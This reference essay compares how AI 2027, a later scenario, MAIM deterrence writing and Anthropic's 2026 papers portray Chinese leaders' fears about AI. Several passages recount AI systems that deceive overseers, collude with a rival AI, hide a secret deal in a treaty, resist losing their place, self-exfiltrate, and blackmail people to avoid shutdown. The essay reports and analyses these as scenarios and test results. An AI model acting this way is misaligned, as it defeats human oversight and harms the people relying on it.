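By the time of a summit in June, the Chinese leaders have come to trust their AI, which advises the government and has produced a great deal of evidence that it is trustworthy. American diplomats tell them that its successor model, DeepCent-2, is probably misaligned, and offer to prove it if China hands over the weights. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse. The Americans then offer a set of tests that China can run in its own data centres. China has older models build and run them, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans ask how long DeepCent-2 has been in charge of security at those data centres, and the discussion makes no progress.

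The warning was correct, but the first refusal was sensible, because the Americans asking for the weights had been sabotaging DeepCent for months. By February, American cyberattacks were slowing China's progress by 40%. That same month, the US President had considered a compromise but chosen a strategy of "We win, they lose" instead. The Chinese leaders made their mistake with the second offer, when they could run the tests without giving anything away but ran them in buildings guarded by the AI under suspicion.

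In July, DeepCent-2 secretly betrays its Chinese overseers in a deal with the American AI, and the two AIs conceal the deal in a peace treaty that both governments welcome. The American AI tells the White House everything, but Chinese leaders know only about the treaty. Around 2030, pro-democracy protests break out in China. The Party's AI systems sabotage its attempt to suppress the protests, and a drone-assisted coup removes the Party from power.

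The General Secretary's two fears from November 2027 both come true, one in each ending. A misaligned AI kills almost everybody in the first, and American superintelligence helps to overthrow his government in the second.

### Why the same leaders act differently

China's leaders behave worse in the ending of AI 2027 where the evidence of AI risk is stronger, so better evidence can't explain the difference. When the General Secretary offers his concessions in one ending, he has an argument from his researchers and whatever has leaked from OpenBrain. By the time the Party picks its quick fix in the other, DeepCent knows that OpenBrain has caught Agent-4 lying and shut it down.

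China's leaders face a different choice in each case. In the race ending, they want a pause that would bind both countries and stop the one that is ahead. In January 2028, they have to decide whether to slow down alone, against a rival with five times as much compute. It's much easier to act on a fear when doing so also helps you win. China doesn't slow down unilaterally in either ending, so its leaders are more consistent than they first appear.

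Distrust matters more in the slowdown ending because Chinese leaders have to rely on American honesty more often. In the race ending, the President turns them down before anyone has to discuss inspectors. In the slowdown ending, they must decide whether to trust American compliance and, later, American evidence about their own AI, and they trust neither after a year of mutual sabotage.

AI 2027 attributes the talk of war to the countries' relative positions in the race. In its summary of the story, the AI Futures Project predicts that the race will end in war, a deal or "effective surrender". The leading country gains a decisive advantage, so the others push for a deal, and if they can't get one they may fight. This reasoning isn't specific to China, so it would presumably apply to the United States if DeepCent were ahead.

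AI 2027 doesn't follow the rule very closely, however. China considers war in the slowdown ending, when its AI is about as good as America's. In the race ending, China is three months behind and the President has just rejected its best offer, which should make war more tempting, but the story doesn't mention anyone considering it. Perhaps the leaders did so off the page, or perhaps the plot needed peace to last long enough for the AIs to take over.

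Kokotajlo and colleagues think the race ending of *AI 2027* is a better prediction than the slowdown ending, which they wrote by asking what would most likely leave humans in control. The race ending therefore deserves more weight as a forecast. In it, a frightened Chinese leader offers concessions. Readers who cite *AI 2027* as evidence that Beijing would fall for a quick fix are relying on the slowdown ending.

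### The Americans make the same mistakes

The Party's quick fix has a close American counterpart. In the race ending, after the committee votes to continue, OpenBrain changes the document that sets out how its AI should behave and retrains the AI a little. The warning signs disappear, and OpenBrain's leaders are "all-too-easily convinced" that they have dealt with the problem. The safety team keeps sending urgent memos, but the company ignores them. Like the Chinese leaders three months later in the other ending, OpenBrain's leaders have good reason to suspect their AI and choose a remedy that won't slow them down.

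Americans also override a warning in the happy ending. In April 2028, OpenBrain has built a superintelligence, and AIs have written most of the argument that it is safe. Some people beg for more time, but OpenBrain continues because DeepCent is close behind, and this time the AI turns out to be aligned. That is partly luck, though OpenBrain had improved its odds by spending months, with hundreds of extra researchers, on models that people could monitor. AI 2027 acknowledges that this ending makes optimistic assumptions about how hard alignment is.

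The Americans who slow down in AI 2027 have an advantage the Chinese lack, which is a whistleblower and a newspaper to print the story. The resulting public pressure is part of why the committee votes to slow down, and the Party never faces anything like it over DeepCent-1. Chinese safety researchers can try to persuade the General Secretary, but if they fail, the scenario gives them nobody else to tell.

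The Americans' other advantage is spare compute. OpenBrain can absorb a two-month delay because the President can give it the data centres of five other companies. The General Secretary's decision to centralise in 2026 helped China keep up, but it also meant that DeepCent was already using almost all of the country's compute, leaving little to add if it had to stop and start again. Even a more cautious leader would have found it hard to copy what the Americans did.

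### A third version of events

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published another scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* It changes two main assumptions. Three American companies are now within a month of one another, and Agent-4 resists when it is about to lose its place at OpenBrain. The writer, who comments as Steven, chose the events with a lot of help from Kokotajlo and Lifland, who consider them at least plausible.

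DeepCent starts more than six months behind, and the Party steals Agent-2 as before. In October 2027 it also steals Agent-4, without knowing that the AI has let the hackers in. American officials in *AI 2027* had worried that a rogue AI would escape to a foreign adversary, as Agent-4 does here. DeepCent's staff let their own AI, Deep-1, study the stolen model. They warn it about possible American trickery, but the model itself is the greater danger.

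Later that month the US government tests Agent-4, judges it more likely than not to be misaligned and shuts it down. It publishes a redacted report, which Chinese experts try to interpret with the help of Deep-1, which is secretly on Agent-4's side. Most remain uncertain but lean towards the view that Agent-4 is well aligned and that Washington got rid of it for refusing to serve American ambitions. The Chinese leaders like this theory because they already believe the United States wants to dominate the world. They treat American evidence about safety as a tactic in the rivalry between the two countries, as they do at the summit in *AI 2027*.

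They still worry that Agent-4 could sabotage DeepCent, so they freeze all their copies of it. No Chinese leader in *AI 2027* does anything comparable. But DeepCent loses little from the freeze, because Deep-1 has learned enough from Agent-4 to be nearly as capable, and the company keeps Agent-4's weights in case it changes its mind. The freeze also comes too late, because Agent-4 has already copied itself to computers around the world.

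This scenario also puts China in the lead for a few weeks, and its leaders show no sign of wanting a pause during that time. Around the same time, the US government, having shut down its best model, seriously considers a joint pause for the first time. In December, when the United States has narrowly regained the lead, China and Russia warn that further American progress could justify a nuclear response. This fits the idea that whichever side is behind wants to stop, but the warning may have another cause, because Agent-4 and its Chinese partner are stirring up hostility to America by then.

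At the end of the year, China signs a treaty that shuts down about 90% of the world's AI compute for several months. A new AI, designed by the existing ones, will enforce it. According to Steven, world leaders wrongly trust this AI because the AIs are much cleverer than they are, they have few options besides war, and they think the treaty is narrower than it is. In the following decades, the Party loses power and realises too late that the AIs have betrayed it.

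The Chinese AI is misaligned in all three storylines, while America builds an aligned one in two of them. *AI 2027* offers some explanation, which is that DeepCent is short of time and expertise. The later scenario gives no reason for Deep-1's misalignment and shows no Chinese attempt to fix it. Steven argues that a country with several leading companies is more likely to have one that succeeds at alignment, which would put a country with a single leading project at a disadvantage.

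The third storyline doesn't independently confirm the others, since Steven took its treaty-enforcing AI from *AI 2027*. He was surprised by how closely his ending resembled the slowdown ending, and he couldn't say whether the resemblance reflected something real or his own lack of imagination. Kokotajlo found the sequence of upheaval and grand treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic, although he said that similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises. He thought the United States might have kept racing and won, or a third world war might have broken out.

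### What the authors have said since

In the sequel, *AI 2040*, China agrees to slow down. *Introducing Plan A* says the team worked especially hard to justify this. It predicts that Chinese leaders would share American worries that AI is moving too fast, disrupting society and possibly threatening human survival. They would also know that they were losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit them.

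These are much the same motives the General Secretary had in November 2027. The larger change is in Washington. In *AI 2027*, China repeatedly seeks arms control or a slowdown, and American leaders keep putting their lead first. In *AI 2040*, a wise President makes the proposal himself. Given how the scenarios portray China, the main obstacle to a deal has been on the American side.

The talks in the slowdown ending failed because the two governments didn't trust each other, but the plan doesn't require trust. It assumes that China will cheat as much as it can, by hiding about 1.5% of its chips and using them to train a dangerous military AI. The team calculates that China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage this way, and wants to finish the dangerous part of the transition before then.

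Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that a shared fear doesn't settle a dispute about power. The two countries would still have to decide who keeps the technological lead, who sets the limits on AI and who inspects sites linked to the military. *AI 2027* partly supports him. In its December 2027, both governments have reasons to want a deal and some idea of how to verify it, but they still can't agree. An enforced tie also appeals to China because the United States would be giving up a lead, which should worry an American president.

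Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of his July 2026 interview. He argues that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing America would slow China as well.

Kokotajlo's view that China piggybacks on American research doesn't fit easily with the slowdown ending, in which OpenBrain spends about two months on safety and DeepCent catches up without stealing another model. Both could be true if China depends on American research now but would depend on it less once its own AIs were doing the research. In that case, an American slowdown would be safest before research is automated. If Kokotajlo is right, American officials who refuse to slow down because of China are probably exaggerating how quickly it would overtake them.

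Kokotajlo isn't confident that any of this will happen. *AI 2040* gives its plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance. That figure reflects Washington's willingness to make the deal as well as China's. He told Axios' *First look* (2026) that it was still good to recommend the right thing to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

Kokotajlo models cooperation on the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. He told Rodriguez and Cox that he imagines hundreds of American and Chinese officials in constant contact, rather than two leaders who sign a treaty and go home. The wartime allies had recently been close to enemies, and the Soviets were spying on the Manhattan Project throughout. Similarly, China in *AI 2027* steals America's best model in February and asks for arms control in August. In Kokotajlo's view, the theft wouldn't show that the request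 was insincere.

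## Why does the AI deterrence proposal expect China to fear a rival's superintelligence?

In *AI 2027*, Chinese leaders want a treaty and consider war because an American company is about to leave them far behind. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, which came out a month earlier, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect Chinese leaders to fear an American superintelligence because, in the writers' view, any government that wanted to survive would fear a rival's superintelligence. Their portrayal contains very little that is specific to China.

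### A government that wants to survive

Hendrycks and colleagues describe governments that compete mainly for security. Such a government can tolerate strong rivals, but not a rival so strong that the government's survival depends on that rival's goodwill. Hendrycks and colleagues think a country that alone had superintelligence would be that strong, because its AIs could invent weapons much faster than anyone else's scientists. Hendrycks gave two examples in a podcast for the legal publication Lawfare, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). AI might find a way to track nuclear submarines, or design a missile shield that works. Either could leave a rival unable to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

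On this account, an American superintelligence project would threaten China whether or not the Americans kept control of the AI. If they kept control, they could use it against China. If they lost control, it could kill people in China along with everyone else. Chinese leaders wouldn't have to work out which was more likely before they objected. In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short version for a general audience published in TIME, Hendrycks and Schmidt wrote that rivals "would not stand idly by if a U.S. monopoly on power was imminent".

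The same reasoning applies to other countries. Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, suggests in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that Russia may have more reason than China to attack American AI projects, since it can't compete by building its own. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) note in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their reply to critics, that even America's allies would have reason to worry about a project that might escape control.

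The Chinese leaders in this portrayal are prudent as well as frightened. Hendrycks thought China and the United States could cooperate to keep dangerous AI away from "rogue actors", a term he told Frazier meant terrorists and others who don't care enough about their own survival. He expected the two countries to keep competing in robotics, chips and drones, and to give up only the attempt to get superintelligence first.

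Aschenbrenner also expected Chinese leaders to become alarmed about superintelligence, but he thought they would respond by racing, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues think they would threaten to wreck the American project. *The Manhattan Trap* supports this part of their case. People justify a race by assuming that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and that governments put survival first. The paper concludes from these same assumptions that a race would make war between great powers more likely, because a country that was losing would have a reason to fight.

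The portrayal is a prediction about what Chinese leaders will think once they share the proposal's view of AI, rather than a report of what anyone in Beijing had said. Hendrycks told Frazier that the idea probably wasn't "on their radar" and that he was describing where the world might be later. He expected more decision-makers to join what Schmidt calls the "San Francisco school", which holds that AI is very powerful and could automate much of the economy this decade.

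### How the deterrent would work

Suppose an American company hands all its AI research over to AIs and could have superintelligence perhaps a year later. Chinese spies find out. Beijing warns Washington to stop, and perhaps disrupts a training run to show it is serious. Washington concludes that it would lose the project anyway, so it holds back. Beijing holds back too, because the Americans could do the same to a Chinese project.

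Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state attacks first to try to stop a dangerous project. Chinese leaders therefore need to be afraid before anything terrible has happened, though they don't all need to fear the same thing.

| Step | What Chinese leaders have to believe | What a fear of losing control would add |
|---|---|---|
| An American project looks threatening | Superintelligence would let America dominate China | The project is alarming even if America means no harm |
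| Chinese spies detect it | American AI research is worth watching | The project's safety measures are worth watching too |
| Beijing threatens sabotage | American domination would be worse than the risk of war | American promises of good behaviour are not enough |
| Washington holds back | Nothing, since this depends on what Americans believe | Nothing |
| Beijing holds back | America would detect and sabotage a Chinese project | A secret Chinese project would be dangerous as well |

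Fear of American domination is enough to motivate every step China takes in the proposal. A Chinese leader who had never heard of misalignment, or thought it was nonsense, could still make the threat and abide by the result. A Chinese threat against an American data centre therefore would not show that Chinese leaders were worried about AI escaping control.

The fear of losing control would matter most if China could build superintelligence without anyone noticing. Fear of American domination would then give its leaders a strong reason to build it, but they might hold back if they also feared the AI itself.

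The reason for a Chinese leader's fear would also affect what America could offer. Delaney suggests that the United States might design its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a new AI without that safeguard. This might reassure a leader who feared Americans, if he believed the promise, but it would do little for one who doubted that the AI would obey its designers.

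### What a double-digit risk would mean

Hendrycks and colleagues think officials in any country could come to accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. Arthur Compton's limit on the risk of catastrophe from the first atomic test was three in a million. These officials might accept more risk than Compton because their alternative is worse, not because they care less about catastrophe. The following example is this reference's own, not from Superintelligence Strategy.

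Suppose a leader values winning the race at 1, a catastrophe at 0, and losing to the rival at L, which is between 0 and 1. If he doesn't race, he loses and gets L. If he races, he has a probability p of losing control of the AI, which would be a catastrophe, and otherwise he wins. Racing is therefore worth 1 − p. He races when this is greater than L, which means p is below 1 − L.

A leader who thinks defeat would be humiliating but bearable might set L at 0.8, and he will race if the chance of catastrophe is below 20%. Another leader expects the rival to overthrow his government and throw him in prison. He sets L at 0.3 and will race if the chance is below 70%. The two men may trust the same scientists and be equally horrified by the thought of human extinction. At a 10% risk they both race, and at 50% only the second does. (Hendrycks told Frazier that he put the overall chance of things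 going extremely badly at about 50-50, down from 80% some years earlier.)

So racing doesn't show that a government is indifferent to the risk, though it may reveal something about its priorities. A leader who races while believing that the risk is 50% must think losing to his rival is closer to catastrophe than to victory. Compton's limit corresponds to an L of 0.999997. A value that high makes sense if human extinction, at the bottom of the scale, is vastly worse than any defeat, because victory and defeat then both belong very near the top.

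The example assumes that the rival's AI is safe. If the rival is just as likely to lose control, staying out of the race doesn't protect the leader from catastrophe, so not racing is worth only (1 − p) × L. That is less than the 1 − p he gets from racing, so he races unless catastrophe is certain.

MAIM is supposed to improve the alternative to racing. If the threat of sabotage also holds the rival back, a leader who doesn't race gets a tie instead of a defeat. Suppose the leader who set L at 0.3 values a tie at 0.9. He is no more cautious than before, but he now races only if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%, where previously he would have accepted anything up to 70%. This works only if he believes the rival has stopped, which requires good spies or inspectors.

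### Do Chinese leaders expect superintelligence?

Delaney breaks the case for MAIM into separate claims and estimates how likely each is. He gives a 70% chance that Chinese leaders will expect an American superintelligence to leave them almost powerless, meaning that the Party would fall or China would cease to be a great power. If they do, he thinks there is a 60% chance that they will respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that all three happen.

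The American response accounts for some of that pessimism. Delaney's estimates imply a 42% chance (0.7 × 0.6) that Chinese leaders both expect to lose their power and act to prevent it, so China is somewhat more likely than not to depart from the portrayal in Superintelligence Strategy. These are one analyst's judgements, and his definition leaves out cases where the threat of an attack makes one unnecessary.

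Chinese leaders may not fear a rival's superintelligence, because they may not think superintelligence is coming. Delaney reports that scepticism about whether large language models can grow into superintelligence is more common among influential people in China than in the United States. If the sceptics are wrong, American superintelligence could surprise the Chinese government. Even if its spies described American progress accurately, the government might not foresee what that progress would lead to. Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that Chinese leaders would have to be very confident that superintelligence would be decisive before they risked a war.

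Michael Mazarr, a researcher at the American think tank RAND, writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that, according to most reports on official thinking in China, Chinese experts don't see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching. They regard the competition as gradual and think that putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Mazarr largely shares the view he attributes to them. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no country ever gets a single chance to dominate the others.

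Hendrycks and Khoja answer that Americans should assume Chinese analysts are "just as alert" as American ones to the strategic importance of AI. This is sensible worst-case planning for American officials, who would be foolish to rely on Chinese ignorance, but MAIM depends on what Chinese leaders actually believe. If they don't see the danger, nobody in Beijing will make the threat that is supposed to restrain Washington. Even if Chinese analysts are alert, leaders may take much longer to persuade. Hendrycks told Frazier that Congress was behind the White House in understanding AI.

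Some critics doubt that the fear would be justified. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Delaney thinks an attempt to disable a whole arsenal would probably leave some warheads, possibly dozens, ready to launch. If so, a Chinese government could survive an American lead. But MAIM depends on what Chinese leaders believe about superintelligence, whether or not they are right, and they might not believe they could survive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make governments quick to shoot in a crisis.

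Delaney therefore lists "increase China's awareness of and concern about risks" among the policies that supporters of MAIM should back. By the same logic, they should hope that Aschenbrenner's essay alerted Beijing, which he worried it might do.

### Could they watch an American project?

Chinese leaders can't threaten a project they don't know about. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, makes this objection most fully. Governments can count chips and data centres, but a new algorithm may matter as much and is much harder to see. American officials said they were surprised in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that had cost far less than its American rivals. Research may also be spread over many laboratories and advance in sudden jumps, which would make it harder to track.

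A government could therefore miss a real bid for superintelligence, or see one that didn't exist. Arnold imagines American officials preparing to attack because China is stockpiling chips, when the chips are actually for a national cloud computing service. Worse, each government might expect the other to strike as soon as it suspected a breakthrough, and so strike first.

Much of this is about Americans watching China, though, and it is easier for the Chinese to watch American laboratories. Arnold calls security at those laboratories "shockingly lax" and thinks Chinese ones are probably much harder to infiltrate. Hendrycks went further, telling Frazier that American AI was "basically an open book" because a hacker who got into the laboratories' Slack messages could follow almost everything they did. He doubted that the laboratories could fix this quickly without losing many of their staff.

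Chinese leaders would have more trouble deciding what the information meant. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest fully automated AI research as a line that no country should cross. But companies automate research gradually, and Delaney notes that the United States could keep adding computing power without ever giving Beijing an obvious moment to object. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a deterrent can be vague. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. That vague threat works because everyone already thinks of destroying a power grid as an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, which weakens the comparison.

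The speed of AI progress is another difficulty for MAIM. *Refining MAIM*, a critique by David Abecassis published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on catastrophic AI risk, calls the proposed red lines unclear and impossible to monitor. It also argues that automated research might reach superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections estimate that this would take months to years. Delaney notes that MAIM needs progress at a moderate pace, because Beijing would be caught unawares if it were too fast and could keep up, with less to fear, if it were too slow.

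Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller warned in an early commentary that these uncertainties would make MAIM dangerous. Mazarr quotes their warning that each side would study the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that bad intelligence could start a war, but they say this is true of any race to superintelligence and that critics are wrong to blame MAIM for it.

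Hendrycks and Khoja have a point, since frightened leaders could misread a chip order even if nobody had proposed deterrence. But if governments come to regard sabotage on suspicion as normal, as the two hope, more of those misreadings could end in attacks. To reduce that risk, they propose that governments start with minor sabotage, keep talking and let inspectors into data centres. They expect governments to accept inspectors only under pressure, which they think the threat of sabotage would provide. The most dangerous period would then be after governments had begun to make threats but before inspectors arrived.

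### Would they attack?

Even leaders who saw the danger clearly might decide to do nothing. Delaney ranks Beijing's options by severity. The mildest are cyberattacks on training runs, followed by deniable sabotage, such as hiring American criminals to cut a data centre's cables. Assassinating researchers and launching missile strikes come next. The most extreme is a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere that would burn out electronics across the United States. He thinks each step is less likely than the one before, though an attack on American soil would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

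The milder options carry risks too. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States said in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They suggest that Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

The leaders in the worked example would disagree about how much risk of nuclear war to accept in an attack. Suppose that nuclear war, like losing control of AI, is worth 0, that an attack which doesn't start one produces a tie worth 0.9, and that doing nothing means defeat. The leader who values defeat at 0.8 attacks only if the chance of nuclear war is below about 11%, while the one who values it at 0.3 will accept a chance of up to about 67%. Chinese threats are therefore most believable if Chinese leaders dread American domination, but that dread would also make them accept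 a large risk of catastrophe in a race. MAIM depends on leaders being desperate enough to attack, and it also has to keep them from racing.

Analysts also disagree about whether an attack would work. Mazarr says neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced AI depends on a few huge data centres, which give off too much heat to hide easily underground, and on chip supply chains that a powerful country could block for months or years. Delaney raises the subtler possibility that China could make the Pentagon afraid to use an American model by planting malicious code in it, or just by claiming to have done so.

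The RAND commentary raised a different problem, which is that a country gains little by giving in. If it halts its project, it loses roughly what it would lose in an attack, so it might as well carry on and hope its rival doesn't attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats are useful even against a country determined to race. It would have to divert money from research to protecting its data centres, and if it ignored every warning, others would know what it intended. That would slow a race without necessarily stopping it.

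Current norms also discourage an attack. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments now treat training an AI as legitimate business and firing missiles at a data centre as unthinkable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change, arguing that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Iran, however, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The comparison shows that a superpower will attack a much weaker country's dangerous project, but it is weak evidence that China would attack a superpower's.

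American officials might mistake a real Chinese warning for a bluff because, as Delaney notes, China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing. A small cyberattack would be more convincing, which is why Hendrycks and Khoja want a ladder of escalating steps. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable. Chinese leaders would then have to choose between accepting American superintelligence and bombing the United States.

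Some critics would make American AI harder to attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Mazarr would disperse and defend data centres and pair this with a formal American promise not to attack Chinese AI. Nobody would be tempted to launch an attack that couldn't succeed, so American safety would depend less on guesses about how much risk Beijing would accept.

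Mazarr's plan makes sense if he is right that superintelligence will come gradually and that Chinese leaders will see this. If they instead feared sudden American domination, they might take the new defences as preparation for it. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting AI projects in ways that could look like a drastic escalation. A promise not to attack Chinese data centres also wouldn't address the main fear of the Chinese leaders in Superintelligence Strategy, which is what Americans might do with their own superintelligence.

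## How does Anthropic portray the Chinese Communist Party?

Chinese leaders in *Superintelligence Strategy* fear what Americans might do with superintelligence. Anthropic worries instead about what the Chinese Communist Party would do with powerful AI. It set out this view in 2026, in Dario Amodei's January essay and its May paper about the year 2028. Both hardly mention what the Party itself might fear about AI.

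### What the Party would do with powerful AI

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asks readers to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. One chapter covers the danger that such an AI turns on people. He discusses the Party in a different chapter, about the danger that somebody uses an obedient AI to seize power.

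Like Aschenbrenner, Amodei thinks AI would free dictators from relying on people who might refuse orders. A government could have armed drones follow every citizen, and could use AI to read everyone's messages and list those who disagree with the government. It might give each person an AI companion that spends years shaping their opinions. Abroad, it might defeat any country that lacked comparable AI, perhaps by finding that country's nuclear submarines. The worst outcome he considers is a global totalitarian dictatorship.

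He puts the Party first on his list of those who might do this, ahead of democracies with strong AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He reasons that China has the world's second-best AI, an autocratic government and a surveillance state that already uses AI to repress the Uyghurs. He bases this argument on China's means and past conduct rather than on what its leaders say they want from powerful AI.

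Amodei distinguishes the Chinese government from the Chinese people. He says he has no animus toward China, and that its people would probably suffer most from the Party's AI while having no say in what it does. Anthropic likewise directs its May paper at the Party and praises China's AI researchers, but it describes their laboratories as under the Party's control. The company thinks the Party would have had first access to a model like its Claude Mythos Preview, which finds and exploits software flaws, if a Chinese laboratory had built one first.

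Jeff Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, sees some validity in this. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he notes that Chinese rules on reporting software vulnerabilities might require a laboratory to share such a model's abilities with the government, though it is unclear whom the rules cover.

*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that "authoritarian" describes how a country treats its own people, and that Amodei should have asked whether China is aggressive. The May paper partly answers this by listing things the Party does abroad, such as hacking foreign governments and selling surveillance technology to other autocrats. Those acts are hostile, but they fall far short of trying to conquer the world.

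### A government that would keep going

Amodei takes misalignment seriously. He describes tests in which Claude, Anthropic's own model, blackmailed fictional employees who were about to shut it down. But he doesn't discuss whether Chinese leaders worry about losing control of AI. He predicts only that if every company in the democracies stopped developing AI, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". His reasons are that AI is so valuable and that nobody could enforce a ban, and neither depends on whether those leaders fear AI.

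Both reasons apply to the United States too. Amodei complains that many American policymakers deny AI is risky at all, and that there is so much money in AI that even simple rules are hard to pass. So his essay doesn't portray the Party as unusually reckless, only its laboratories as beyond the reach of American law.

He is sceptical about most international cooperation on AI, but thinks countries might agree on restraint over biological weapons, since "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks". Dictators presumably don't want AI to overthrow them either, so it's odd that he doesn't extend the argument to misalignment. The difference may be that a government loses little by stopping AI from helping terrorists, whereas the AI that might escape its control would also make it rich and powerful.

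Amodei's own plan doesn't require Chinese consent. The democracies would refuse to sell China chips and chipmaking equipment, which he expects would slow China for a few years until it could make its own. The democracies could spend that time building AI more carefully and still finish comfortably ahead.

In January, Amodei couldn't see how anyone would persuade authoritarian governments to stop developing AI. By September he was proposing, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), to slow AI in three steps, the last of which is an attempt to coordinate with such governments "to the extent this is possible". ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes him as writing that "global pacing will require cooperation with China".

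He says he wants to slow down because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to. These developments strengthen the case for seeking Chinese cooperation, but they don't make it more likely.

### Two versions of 2028

The two futures in Anthropic's May paper diverge because Washington makes different choices.

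| | America far ahead | Neck and neck |
|---|---|---|
| What Washington did | Tightened chip controls, disrupted the copying of American models and promoted American AI at home and abroad | Left the loopholes open or loosened the controls |
| American lead in 2028 | 12–24 months and growing | A few months |
| Chinese AI abroad | Competes only in a narrow group of autocracies | Sells widely because it is cheap and good enough |
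| Security | American AI protects networks and deters attacks | Chinese hackers get into critical systems in most countries |
| Influence | Washington has leverage over Beijing on AI rules and trade | Authoritarian governments shape the rules |

Anthropic thinks Chinese companies can get around the existing chip controls. Prosecutors have accused a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Chinese companies also train models on American chips in South-East Asia, because American law restricts the sale of chips but not their remote use. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369–22 to close that gap, but the Senate hadn't passed the bill by May. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. With tighter controls, America might have about 11 times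 as much computing power as China's AI industry.

The copying is called distillation, or training one model on the answers of another. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this, and wants Congress to make the practice clearly illegal. When American security agencies made a similar accusation in September, China's Commerce Ministry called it groundless and said many AI companies distil models, ABC News reported.

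The third policy is faster adoption. A country with slightly weaker models could still gain more from AI if it put them to use sooner, and Anthropic thinks China might do so. Ding doubts it because Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate.

In the futures Anthropic's paper describes, the Party wants to lead the world in AI and has spent tens of billions of dollars trying. Americans make all the important choices, and the Party uses whatever advantage those choices leave it. Its leaders never have to decide how much danger to accept, whereas in *AI 2027* a frightened General Secretary offers concessions to stop the race.

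### Safety at Chinese laboratories

Anthropic acknowledges that a growing number of researchers and policy experts in China worry about AI safety, but argues that this hasn't changed what the laboratories do. In 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories published any safety test results, and none published tests of whether their models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common trick for getting past safeguards, a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Another assessment found that Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, failed to refuse requests about such weapons far more often than leading American models.

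These figures are a good reason to worry about what criminals and terrorists could do with Chinese models. They are much weaker evidence about loss of control, since a model can refuse every malicious request and still be misaligned. They also describe companies rather than the Party. A company short of chips and money may neglect safeguards whatever its government believes, and some laboratories may run tests they don't publish.

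Many Chinese laboratories also release their model weights, which lets users remove any safeguards. In May, Anthropic thought the laboratories were starting to keep their best models to themselves. But in July, according to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026), Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, which ranked above most American models.

Anthropic's remedy is a large American lead, because it expects companies in a close race to skip safety checks. Ding isn't convinced that a lead would be safer. He cites a theoretical paper by Armstrong and colleagues about a race in which each team knows only its own progress. In that race, adding teams increases the danger when capability is low but reduces it when capability is higher.

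### Would a country that is behind bargain?

Anthropic argues that a lead would also make Chinese cooperation on safety more likely, for two reasons. The first is that a country with the best AI has more influence over how experts elsewhere handle safety, which doesn't depend on Beijing having any particular motive. The second is that a large lead would give Washington "significant leverage" to win Beijing's cooperation.

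The claim about leverage seems to assume that Chinese leaders see safety cooperation as a concession, to be made only when they need something in return. If they mainly feared AI escaping control, they would have reason to cooperate whether they were ahead or behind. Aschenbrenner made a similar assumption when he proposed offering China a deal once America had clearly won.

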